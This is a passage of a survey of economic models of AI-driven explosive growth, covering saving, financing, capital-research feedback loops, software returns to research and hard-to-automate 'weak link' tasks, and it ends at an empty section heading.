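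The $15,000, however, is the cost of one year's work, while the equation uses the price of the whole machine. The figure is the computation a brain performs in a year divided by the computation a dollar buys over a chip's three-year life. On the same assumptions, one chip does the work of 1.6 people and costs $60,000 including electricity, so an AI worker costs $37,500 and lasts three years. Gross growth is then about 16% a year, and replacing worn-out chips uses up all of it. For growth to reach 30%, an AI worker would have to cost about $6,700, less than a fifth of $37,500.

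That correction matters less than it would have in 2023, because the inputs are now well out of date. The economic data are from 2019, the brain estimate is from 2020, and the H100 is no longer new. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the cost of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would close the gap by about 2029, but recent progress has been far quicker. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. Output per dollar therefore rose roughly ninefold each year, a pace that would close a fivefold or sixfold gap in under a year.

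This doesn't show that AI workers are now cheap enough, because the estimate covers only the kinds of work that AI already does. The c in the formula is the price of a complete worker, which has no finite value while machines can't do some essential part of the job. The supply of chips also limits the number of potential AI workers. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as capable and efficient as the brain, all the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI workers. That is around a twentieth of the American workforce, although the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months.

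Growth would also be slower if investment took time to become working machines. Erdil and Besiroglu call this loss minor. By their equation, an average delay of two years cuts growth from 30% to 21%, which is still extraordinary but well short of their definition of explosive.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise another objection themselves. An economy with twice as many people and machines makes twice as much of the same things, but if machine workers multiply while the human population stays the same, each person has to find a use for far more output. They reply that most people could consume much more without any new technology, since raising everyone in a country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output many times over. This reply supports a very large rise in output but is a less convincing case for growth that never slows. They don't strongly endorse the calculation,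 and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Could lower saving stop the acceleration?

All these growth rates assume that people go on saving the same fraction of output. They might save less once they expected to be much richer. Economists study this with the investor's Euler equation, which describes how someone divides spending between now and later:

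growth of consumption = (R − ρ) / η

R is the return on investment after depreciation, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. With ρ at 2% and η at 2, consumption grows by 9% a year if the return is 20%, and by 19% if it is 40%. People with an η of 4 are more reluctant to wait, so their consumption grows by 4.5% and 9.5% a year at the same two returns.

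A higher η makes growth slower but doesn't stop it from accelerating. When A rises, the return on capital rises without limit, and so does the growth rate of consumption. The saving rate may fall, but in the long run it approaches 1/η, not zero. Trammell and Korinek conclude that lower saving could prevent acceleration only if η itself rose fast enough as people became richer, so that they cared less and less about having more in the future. The argument is weaker when A is fixed, because R is constant and investors will stop adding to their capital if R is no higher than ρ.

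The saving rate could also rise. In the running example, people save 20% of output and capital earns 40% of it. If the owners of capital do all the saving, they save half of their income. As machine workers take over, the owners' share of income approaches 100% and the economy's saving rate approaches 50%. At $10,000 per AI worker and a labour exponent of 0.6, growth would then be about 60% a year instead of 21%. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital. They also mention models with the opposite result, in which retired people hold most of the capital and spend it.

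### Fast growth with a constant human share

The collapse in people's share of income has one exception, Trammell and Korinek's special case in which machines build machines but consumer goods still need people. If the capital stock grows at a constant rate, g_K, and the workforce is constant, the Cobb-Douglas function for consumer goods makes consumption grow at

g_C = α × g_K

If the capital stock grows by 30% a year and α is 0.4, consumption and wages both grow by 12% a year. If machines become better at building machines, the capital stock grows faster and consumption growth accelerates too. People still receive 60% of consumer spending. Their share of total income is also constant, but it is lower because machine-building counts as output too. That share is about 43% if half of all capital is building machines.

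In this case, a higher labour exponent permanently slows growth. With an exponent of 0.7, the same 30% growth in capital raises consumption by only 9% a year. A higher exponent has the opposite effect when machines replace people everywhere, so the effect of the labour share depends on where in the economy human work remains necessary.

The exception also requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one in consumer goods. If machines were easier to substitute for people than that, the human share would fall to zero, and if they were harder to substitute, human labour would hold consumption back. Trammell and Korinek see some resemblance to recent decades, in which manufacturing came to use more capital while services still needed many workers. But one of them examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little sign that machines were beginning to multiply in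 this way.

### Who would pay for the machines?

Firms have to fund the first machine workers from the savings of an economy in which people still earn most of the income. If automation reduces wages, it may also reduce the savings that pay for more automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines this problem using a Cobb-Douglas production function with capital and a mix of human and AI labour. In the model, workers, owners of capital and owners of AI each save a fixed fraction of their income. "Breakaway" occurs when the two groups of owners save enough to maintain all the machines and pay for the next round of automation without the workers' savings.

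Suppose output is 100, of which capital earns 40 and labour 60. Owners save 30% of their income and workers save 15%. Maintaining the existing capital and AI costs 15 a year, and further automation costs 6. At first owners save 12 and workers save 9, which just covers both costs. Breakaway requires owners to save 21 alone, so they need an income of 70. They reach it when AI earns 30 of labour's 60, and human workers then still receive 30% of all income.

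With a labour exponent of 0.7, capital earns only 30% of income and AI has to earn 40% for breakaway, which again leaves people with 30%. As long as the owners of capital and the owners of AI save the same fraction of their income, the condition for breakaway depends on people's share of income, not on labour's exponent. Breakaway also doesn't require full automation.

Automation remains self-financing only if each step adds enough saving to cover any increase in the cost of the next. Saving can rise because output rises or because income shifts from workers to owners. Edhan and Hellman find that the shift in income can be enough even when a step reduces output. Their result applies to automation that follows a set course. In Hanson's model, firms would not take a step that reduces output, because they install machines only where machines are cheaper than workers.

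More AI labour always increases owners' savings in this model. With other capital held constant, it lowers workers' income if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour is above 1/α, and raises it if the elasticity is below 1/α. This threshold is 2.5 for a labour exponent of 0.6 and 3.3 for an exponent of 0.7. Hanson's machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, so workers' savings shrink as machine workers multiply. But this doesn't reduce total saving if owners save a larger fraction of their income than workers do. In the example above, moving 15 units of income from workers to owners raises total saving from 21 to 23.25. Lack of finance is therefore a serious obstacle mainly if owners save a smaller fraction of their income than workers do, or if automation lowers output.

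Caballero identifies a different obstacle. His model uses Hanson's production function and the same break-even point, but limits how much AI the economy can absorb. As owners become richer, they save more and accept a lower return. The economy can therefore settle in either of two states, one with little capital and almost no AI, and one with a great deal of both. If investors value capital correctly, an economy in the poorer state stays there, because its owners aren't rich enough to accept the return that AI offers. A period of excessive optimism can move it to the richer state by raising share prices and investment. If the optimism ends before enough capital is in place, the economy falls back. Otherwise it stays rich even after share prices drop.

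This trap exists only while the return on AI capital is below what owners in the poorer state demand. Higher productivity or cheaper AI workers raise that return, and if it rises far enough, the poorer state disappears. Financing could therefore delay the build-up of machine workers for a long time if they remain expensive, but is unlikely to prevent it if they keep getting cheaper.

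## The view that automated research can push growth past a threshold

Growth can also accelerate while many tasks still need people, if a richer economy improves its technology faster. Economists describe technology as a stock of ideas that research adds to. If machines can do some of the research, extra output can be invested in more machines, the machines produce new ideas, and the ideas raise output again. Whether this feedback fades or builds up depends on its strength over one full round, which depends partly on the labour share.

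### The loop between capital and ideas

Aghion and colleagues included this loop among their examples of how AI could make growth explosive. It consists of two equations:

dK/dt = s × A^σ × K^α × L^(1−α) − δK

dA/dt = c × K^b × A^(1−β)

The first equation is Solow's rule for capital, except that A is now the stock of ideas and 1% more ideas raises output by σ%. The second equation describes research. Machines do a fraction b of the research tasks, so b is capital's exponent in research. People do the rest, and their constant contribution is part of c. The number β measures diminishing returns, or how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. (Aghion and colleagues write 1−φ for β.) Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas, c × K^b / A^β. If β is 3.1, each doubling of the stock of ideas divides the growth rate from a given research effort by 2^3.1,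 or about 8.6.

Suppose the stock of ideas increases by 1%. Output rises by σ%, people invest part of the gain, and after the usual shrinking rounds capital is σ/(1−α)% higher. In the other direction, 1% more capital raises research by b%. Ideas then grow faster than before until A^β is also b% higher, which takes b/β% more ideas. One full round therefore multiplies the original increase by

γ = [σ/(1−α)] × [b/β]

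If γ is 0.8, an initial 1% increase leads to further increases of 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, for a total of 5%. If γ is exactly 1, growth is steady. If γ is 1.2, each round is larger than the last and growth is hyperbolic.

### A proof found by ChatGPT

Counting rounds is a good guide to the answer but doesn't prove it, because capital and ideas change continuously and at the same time. Aghion and colleagues' 2019 proof contained an error. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones suspected that a cleaner one existed and thought the problem would make a good test for AI models. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved the problem in December 2025, and Jones (2026) published the solution the following month in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*.

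The equations are awkward because K and A each appear on the right-hand side of their own equation. The new proof removes them with a change of variables:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β

By the chain rule, dk/dt equals (1−α) × K^(−α) × dK/dt. The factor K^(−α) cancels the K^α in Solow's rule, and the same thing happens to A in the research equation. Without depreciation, this leaves

dk/dt = c₁ × a^n, where n = σ/β

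da/dt = c₂ × k^m, where m = b/(1−α)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Each variable now depends only on the other, and m × n equals γ.

The next step is to find how k and a grow relative to each other. Dividing the first equation by the second gives k^m dk = (c₁/c₂) × a^n da. Integrating both sides shows that k^(m+1) eventually grows in proportion to a^(n+1). (Jones's note reaches the same relation by differentiating the equation for a once more.) Substituting this into the equation for a gives

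da/dt = C × a^p, where p = m(n+1)/(m+1)

and C is another constant. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, provided that p is above one. The inequality m(n+1) > m+1 simplifies to mn > 1, which is the same as γ > 1.

In the note's example, α, b and β are all one half. Then m = 1, n = 2σ and p = σ + ½, so growth is hyperbolic if σ is above one half. With σ = 1, p is 1.5, even though people still do half the tasks in both production and research.

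Depreciation can delay the explosion, but it doesn't change the condition for it. Ideas never wear out in this model, so a keeps rising. Even if all saving went into replacing worn-out machines, k would rise in proportion to a^n. That would make da/dt proportional to a^(mn), so growth would still be hyperbolic if mn is above one.

### Why a low labour share strengthens the loop

The labour exponent is in the denominator of γ because it limits how much capital, and so how many research machines, an economy can build from a new idea. When σ = 1, a 1% increase in ideas eventually raises capital by 1.4% if the labour exponent is 0.7, and by 2.5% if it is 0.4.

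Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated β at 3.1 for the American economy as a whole. If machines did all of the research, so that b = 1, the strength of the loop would be

γ = 1 / [3.1 × (1−α)]

γ is above one only if the labour exponent is below 1/3.1, or about 0.32. With an exponent of 0.6, γ is 0.54. Each improvement in technology would then have slightly more than twice its usual long-run effect, but growth wouldn't keep accelerating. If machines did only half the research, the exponent would have to be below 0.16 for γ to exceed one.

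The labour exponent that has to fall to 0.32 is the one on goods tasks that still need people, and automating production lowers it. Starting from 0.6, about today's labour share, it reaches 0.32 when firms have automated about 46% of labour's tasks. Fully automated research combined with automation of roughly half of ordinary work would therefore be enough. That is still a great deal of automation, but without automated research, machine workers would have to replace people completely before investment could sustain growth.

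### Adding software and hardware research

This loop adds more machines but leaves out research that makes them better at research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an "innovation network" in which progress in one kind of research helps the others. Their condition for hyperbolic growth covers four sectors: the production of goods, software research, hardware research, and general research on all other technology. AI performs a fraction f of labour's tasks in each sector, and f can differ between sectors.

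The condition follows from an accounting of what makes AI labour grow. The amount of AI labour, C, depends on how much the economy spends on computers, how much computing each dollar buys, and how much work software gets out of each unit of computing. Spending grows in line with output in the long run, so

g_C = g_Y + g_H + g_S

where g_H and g_S are the growth rates of hardware and software quality.

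Research determines g_H and g_S. If 1% more research input eventually improves a technology by r%, the technology grows r times as fast as the input. With a constant number of human researchers, the input grows at f × g_C. The three research sectors therefore have the growth rates

g_S = r_S × f_S × g_C

g_H = r_H × f_H × g_C

g_A = r_A × f_A × g_C

where A is productivity in the economy as a whole. Output still follows the earlier formula for AI labour, g_Y = g_A/(1−α) + f_Y × g_C. Substituting all of these into the first equation gives

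g_C = [f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α)] × g_C

The sum in brackets is the amount of extra AI labour that 1% more AI labour eventually produces, just as γ was for ideas. Growth is hyperbolic if

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

(This assumes an elasticity of substitution of one and no fixed resources. Davidson and colleagues also treat both complications, which later sections take up.)

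If AI does no software or hardware research, the inequality can be rearranged into the condition for the capital-ideas loop, f_A r_A / [(1−α)(1−f_Y)] > 1. The denominator contains the exponent on goods tasks that still need people, as it did in the earlier case where half of ordinary work had to be automated.

### The calibration and its thresholds

Davidson and colleagues use a labour share of 0.6 and returns to research of 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general technology. The last two figures come from Bloom and colleagues, who found that research on computer chips increased about 18-fold from the early 1970s to 2014, or slightly more than four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research. The figure of 0.32 for general technology is 1/3.1.

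The evidence for the software figure is weaker. The figure comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which estimates a return of 0.825 for chess programs, the field with the best data. For four other areas of software, the estimated ranges are so wide that returns could be several times higher or well below one.

The next table shows what fraction of labour's tasks AI must perform for growth to become hyperbolic, assuming the same fraction in every sector listed and no automation elsewhere.

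| Sectors that AI automates | Labour exponent 0.5 | Labour exponent 0.6 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 13.1% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Software and hardware research | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All except hardware research | 37.9% | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| Goods and general research | 61.0% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| General research alone | impossible | impossible | impossible |

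For all four sectors with a labour exponent of 0.6, the calculation is

1 / (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.32/0.6) = 1/7.53 = 13.3%

Changing the exponent to 0.5 or 0.7 changes only the last term, from 0.53 to 0.64 or 0.46 respectively. When AI automates every sector, the total is above seven, so the labour share hardly matters. If AI automates only goods and general research, the total is about 1.5, and the same change moves the threshold by almost eight percentage points. If AI automates only software research, even complete automation brings the total to exactly one, where growth is steady.

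The formula behind the 13% figure again applies only once AI does all the work in its tasks. Here that takes at least 15 units of AI labour for every 100 people in each sector.

Growth would also speed up well before the threshold. If the population, including researchers, grows by 1% a year, then on the same calibration output grows in the long run by 1.5% a year without automation, by 5.6% if AI does 10% of the tasks in every sector, and by 14% if it does 12%. These rates are steady, but the economy would take a long time to reach them, as in Zeira's model.

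### Why the labour share enters only one term

Software and hardware research add to AI labour directly. Better chips provide more AI workers for the same money whether labour earns 50% or 70% of national income, so the labour share does not affect these two terms.

The labour share cancels out in goods production, as it did earlier, because the feedback through capital undoes the initial multiplication by 1−α.

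A 1% productivity gain from general research raises output by 1% at once, because it makes capital and labour more productive by the same proportion. Capital accumulation then multiplies the gain by 1/(1−α). In the other three sectors, the initial multiplication by the labour share cancels this effect. A low labour share therefore makes general research more powerful but leaves the other sectors' contributions unchanged.

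The exception depends on the units used to measure technical progress. Economists often measure it by how much more effective it makes workers, instead of how much more productive it makes all inputs. In those units, a 1% improvement initially raises output by only (1−α)%, and the labour share cancels from the fourth term too. The returns to research would then need a new estimate in the same units. If the 0.32 had already measured progress in workers' effectiveness, dividing it by 0.6 would count the effect of capital twice.

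### How much depends on the returns to hardware

The thresholds are far more sensitive to the returns to research than to the labour share. In this calibration, hardware's return of 5 makes up most of the all-sector total of 7.53. If that return were 1, the threshold for all four sectors would rise from 13% to 28%. Doubling the return to general research would lower the threshold only from 13% to 12.4%.

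The hardware figure comes from four decades of unusually regular progress in chip density, which may not be a good guide to the next few decades. Chips and software both eventually reach physical limits, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that returns must fall below one at some stage. Hyperbolic growth therefore describes a temporary period of rapid acceleration, and nobody knows how much improvement would be possible before it ended.

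Chan and colleagues also note that Bloom and colleagues measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as researchers. AI that replaces only the researchers increases only part of that input. Douglas and Verstyuk found a capital exponent of about 0.20 in research organisations. If that holds for all three kinds of research and laboratories keep a fixed amount of equipment, as in the short run, AI has 80% of the assumed effect on research, and the all-sector threshold rises from 13% to 16%. If laboratories buy more equipment as the economy grows, as in the long run, this second source of growth lowers the threshold to 12%, slightly below the original 13%.

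### Estimates for software

Most of the recent debate concerns software, because AI companies can put better software to use almost immediately. It centres on whether fully automated software research could sustain its own acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, which requires r_S to be above one.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also found central estimates of the return above one, but with wide margins of error. Two estimates from autumn 2026 are closer to one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) put the return at about 1, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) put it at 1.07.

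| Source | What the estimate covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several areas of software | none | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | none |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

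(Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals. The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals.)

Across Tadepalli's range, the all-sector threshold varies only between 11% and 14%, because hardware makes up most of the total. If the feedback loop runs through software alone, the outcomes across the same range vary from feedback that soon fades to very strong acceleration.

The newer estimates divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This method is correct if progress has been steady, because research input must then have grown just fast enough to offset diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, research staff and computing for experiments have each tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all sources of progress are counted, which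 would give a return of 2.1 with the same growth in inputs.

Earlier studies mostly measured how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. Tadepalli instead measures how much computing a finished model uses, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on it. One estimate based on a test of graduate-level science questions suggests that this requirement falls by a factor of 3.2 each year. That estimate rests on a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates for training and arrives at a factor of 2.5. Staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the ratio of the efficiency growth rate to the staff growth rate is 1.07.

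That ratio counts only staff as research input, but AI companies also use a lot of computing for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two thirds of research spending and that it has grown faster than staff. Using their figures for research input would reduce Tadepalli's return from 1.07 to about 0.8.

### Does research run out of computing?

The computing needed for experiments is a larger problem for the software loop. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input and its supply is fixed, adding AI researchers increases only the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective return to a third of its measured value. Even their highest central estimate, 1.89, would fall to about 0.6, too low for software research to sustain its own acceleration.

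The conclusion changes when the stock of computers can grow. In the four-sector economy, better chips and higher spending also provide more computing for experiments, so software research speeds up even where AI hasn't replaced the researchers. Giving experimental computing an exponent of two thirds in software research lowers the all-sector threshold from 13% to about 9%. The need for computing is therefore a strong objection to a software-only explosion over a few months, but not to a slower one that includes the chip industry and the rest of the economy.

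Both calculations assume that researchers and computing combine in Cobb-Douglas form. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to test how easily one can replace the other. Two versions of their model gave different results, so the question is still open.

### Problems with the historical data

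Software estimates also depend on imperfect measures of research. For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers on natural language processing, which leaves out discoveries from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that language models now use. Data from AI companies alone leave out the academic research those companies draw on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have, so including them would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimated return.

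Other errors work in the opposite direction. Companies rapidly increased the computing they used to train models during the same period, and some software improvements help much more at large scale. Chan and colleagues warn that studies may attribute to research gains that came partly from more computing. With a fixed stock of chips, the same research might achieve less. However, most studies cover only a model's initial training and omit later training and better tools, which may have contributed a large share of recent progress.

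Success in a field can also attract researchers, so a correlation between staff and progress doesn't show that the staff caused the progress. *Estimating Idea Production* finds statistically significant evidence that more research improved chess programs, but considers the evidence weak because it can't correct for this problem. It also finds that dividing growth rates, the method used for the newest software estimates, probably overstates the return for chess substantially.

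These errors don't all bias the estimates in the same direction, and none of the studies can measure their size. A software return close to one is a reasonable middle estimate, but the evidence doesn't show whether the return is above or below one.

### Using evidence about people to predict AI researchers

Even perfect historical data would cover only human researchers, whose numbers usually grow by a few per cent a year, though they have roughly doubled each year in recent AI research. Automated research could increase the workforce by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The standard research equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Ho and Whitfill object that experiments take time and that some discoveries have to come before others. This suggests that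 extra AI researchers would add less than the historical return implies, at least when their numbers grow very quickly.

The equation also treats the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. This implies that a large enough group of first-year students could do better AI research than the best scientist in the field. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability lets AI do research tasks that previously needed people. If the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, software progress can accelerate indefinitely only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

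In Tadepalli's simulations, capability improves fast enough in 85% of cases, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. The simulations depend on assumed ranges for uncertain inputs, so these percentages are not probabilities that an explosion will happen, but they suggest that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

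Gains in AI models' ability could also make the historical estimates too low. If one brilliant AI researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, better models could add more to research than we would expect from their number alone. But ability may improve more slowly than efficiency, and nobody has measured how much research input a given gain in ability is equivalent to.

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid this problem by estimating how much AI already speeds up research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. If the return to research is 1, their model implies that software progress becomes self-sustaining once each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points models had gained since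 February 2025, this is about 9% a point. The reported gain is probably too high, so the software loop was well short of sustaining itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

In the four-sector condition, 9% a point corresponds to a software term, f_S r_S, of slightly less than 0.6, so the other sectors need to provide about 0.4. Under Davidson and colleagues' calibration, that requires AI to perform 6–7% of labour's tasks in each of them. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If this more direct measure of automation is used for f_S, the requirement for the other sectors rises to about 11%.

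Both calculations assume that AI labour is equally useful in every sector. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will first become much better at narrow tasks with quick, reliable feedback, such as improving algorithms, without similar progress in the rest of the economy. Software research could then accelerate while output grew at nearly its old rate. Automating hardware research would make the most difference, since each percentage point of automation there adds five times as much to the condition as a point in software or goods, and more than nine times as much as a point in general research.

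## The view that hard-to-automate tasks keep growth slow

The thresholds for hyperbolic growth assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, θ, is one. In this Cobb-Douglas case, more work on one task can always make up for less work on another, so AI labour has the same exponent however much of it there is. Many tasks can't replace each other so easily. A hospital with a million AI systems to read its scans still needs someone to operate on the patients, and a second million would hardly help. Economists who expect growth to stay slow think most production works like this, and in their models θ is below one.

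### How AI labour's exponent shrinks

Suppose AI does a fraction f of labour's tasks and people do the rest. AI labour, C, spreads evenly over its tasks and the human workforce, L, over the others. Effective labour is then

[f^(1/θ) × C^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f)^(1/θ) × L^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

As θ approaches one, this turns into the earlier expression, C^f × L^(1−f), apart from a constant. Differentiating it shows that 1% more AI labour raises effective labour by η%, where

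η = 1 / [1 + x^(1/θ) × (C/L)^((1−θ)/θ)]

and x is the ratio of human to automated tasks, (1−f)/f. AI labour's exponent in the production function is (1−α) × η. With θ equal to one, η is simply f. With θ below one, η shrinks as AI labour becomes more abundant. The table shows this for x = 1, which means that AI does half of labour's tasks.

| AI labour per human worker (C/L) | η if θ = 1 | η if θ = 0.8 | η if θ = 0.5 | η if θ = 0.3 |
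|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

For θ = 0.5 and x = 1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + C/L), so η is 1/2 when C/L is 1 and 1/101 when C/L is 100. As C/L rises from 1 to 100, effective labour rises from 2 to 3.96 times the human workforce, and it can never exceed 4 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, it would rise from 2 to 20 times over the same range and keep rising as C/L increased further.

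(As before, the formula applies once AI does all the work in its tasks. Until then η rises with C/L, so an economy with little AI labour shows no sign of the bottleneck.)

With a labour exponent of 0.6 and half of labour's tasks open to AI, people's share of income fell to 30% under Cobb-Douglas and stayed there. With θ = 0.5, it also falls to 30% when there is one unit of AI labour per worker, but it recovers to 59% when there are a hundred. It recovers because AI's output becomes so cheap that almost all of labour's income goes to the people doing the tasks that AI can't.

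The bottleneck can also switch off an acceleration that has already begun. With fixed exponents, growth became hyperbolic once AI did about 13% of labour's tasks in all four sectors of Davidson and colleagues' model. With θ below one, η has to stay above 13%. If the automated fraction stops rising, η drops below that level once AI labour per worker reaches the following amounts:

| Fraction of labour's tasks that AI does | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.3 |
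|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 530 | 52 |
| 99% | 64,000 | 1,600 |

The labour exponent only slightly affects these figures, through the term for general research. They depend mainly on how many tasks are left for people and how much the economy relies on those tasks.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links". People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. Jones accepts that AI could accelerate growth, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

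Computers' share of income supports this argument. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) points out that computers earned about 4.3% of American business income at the end of the 1990s and earn about 3% now. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, but its price fell even faster. The share falls like this when θ is below one and machines get better mainly at tasks they already do. New tasks for computers would have pushed the share up, so its decline shows that computers improved faster than their range of uses grew. The same may not be true of AI, which can learn new tasks more easily.

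Jones uses radiology as an example from the labour market. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only one part of the job. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages would fall because AI could take over all their tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much an economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

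[1/(1−s)]^(θ/(1−θ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% if θ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by about 1% if θ is 0.3. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by a little under 20% when θ is 0.3.

That last figure is much too low as a forecast because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the people who used to do cognitive work sat idle. If they instead moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double, and output would rise by 48% instead of just under 20%. Once other capital had grown in proportion, output would be 2.7 times its original level. The true gain would be smaller, because retraining would be slow and many people would be worse at their new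 jobs, but hard-to-automate tasks still limit the gain far less when people can move into them.

The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on Jones's essay to argue that AI's abilities can grow very quickly while overall economic growth rises only modestly in the medium term. Jones expects larger effects in the long run, and believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

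### What automation added to American growth

Jones and Tonetti divided the growth of the American private business sector between 1950 and 2023 into its sources to find out how much weak links had mattered. In their model, output comes from a fixed list of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Either capital or labour can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Machines and people can become more productive at every task, at different rates.

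One result of the model is that the switch from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at the time. A firm switches when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing on the first day. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person would have improved much more slowly. Productivity growth is therefore

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

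The baseline consists of people's own improvement at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth.

To separate these terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did at each date. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, firms automated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

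Automation makes workers look more productive, since the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks. With θ = 0.3, automating 1.7% of human tasks a year raises the measured productivity of labour by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. The actual growth rate was 2.3%, so automation can explain all of it, leaving a baseline of about −0.1% a year. This baseline excludes the contribution of education, which the official statistics had already removed. Jones and Tonetti suspect that today's graduates would not be much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

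Total productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In the computer industry the difference was at least 9.5 points.

Jones and Tonetti next asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of productivity growth disappears. Capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, because machines become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks and their output becomes very cheap. The fall in capital's share is the shrinking exponent from the formula for η, applied to all machines.

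In the actual economy, new tasks for machines offset the fall in capital's share, as in the earlier simulation, where that share levelled off at about a third. AI could make either effect outweigh the other, so the exponent may not stay constant in the future even though the labour share was constant in the past.

These results depend heavily on the estimates from ChatGPT:

| | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.3, half as much automation |
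|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement minus people's, in points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Productivity growth lost if automation stops in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | no estimate |

A loss of more than 100% means that productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the advantage of machines almost vanishes. The list also contains only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist now. Jones and Tonetti treat newer work as a new way of doing an old task, so it can't appear on the list as a separate task. If many people have moved into entirely new kinds of work, machines do less than 81% of today's tasks.

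### Two simulated futures

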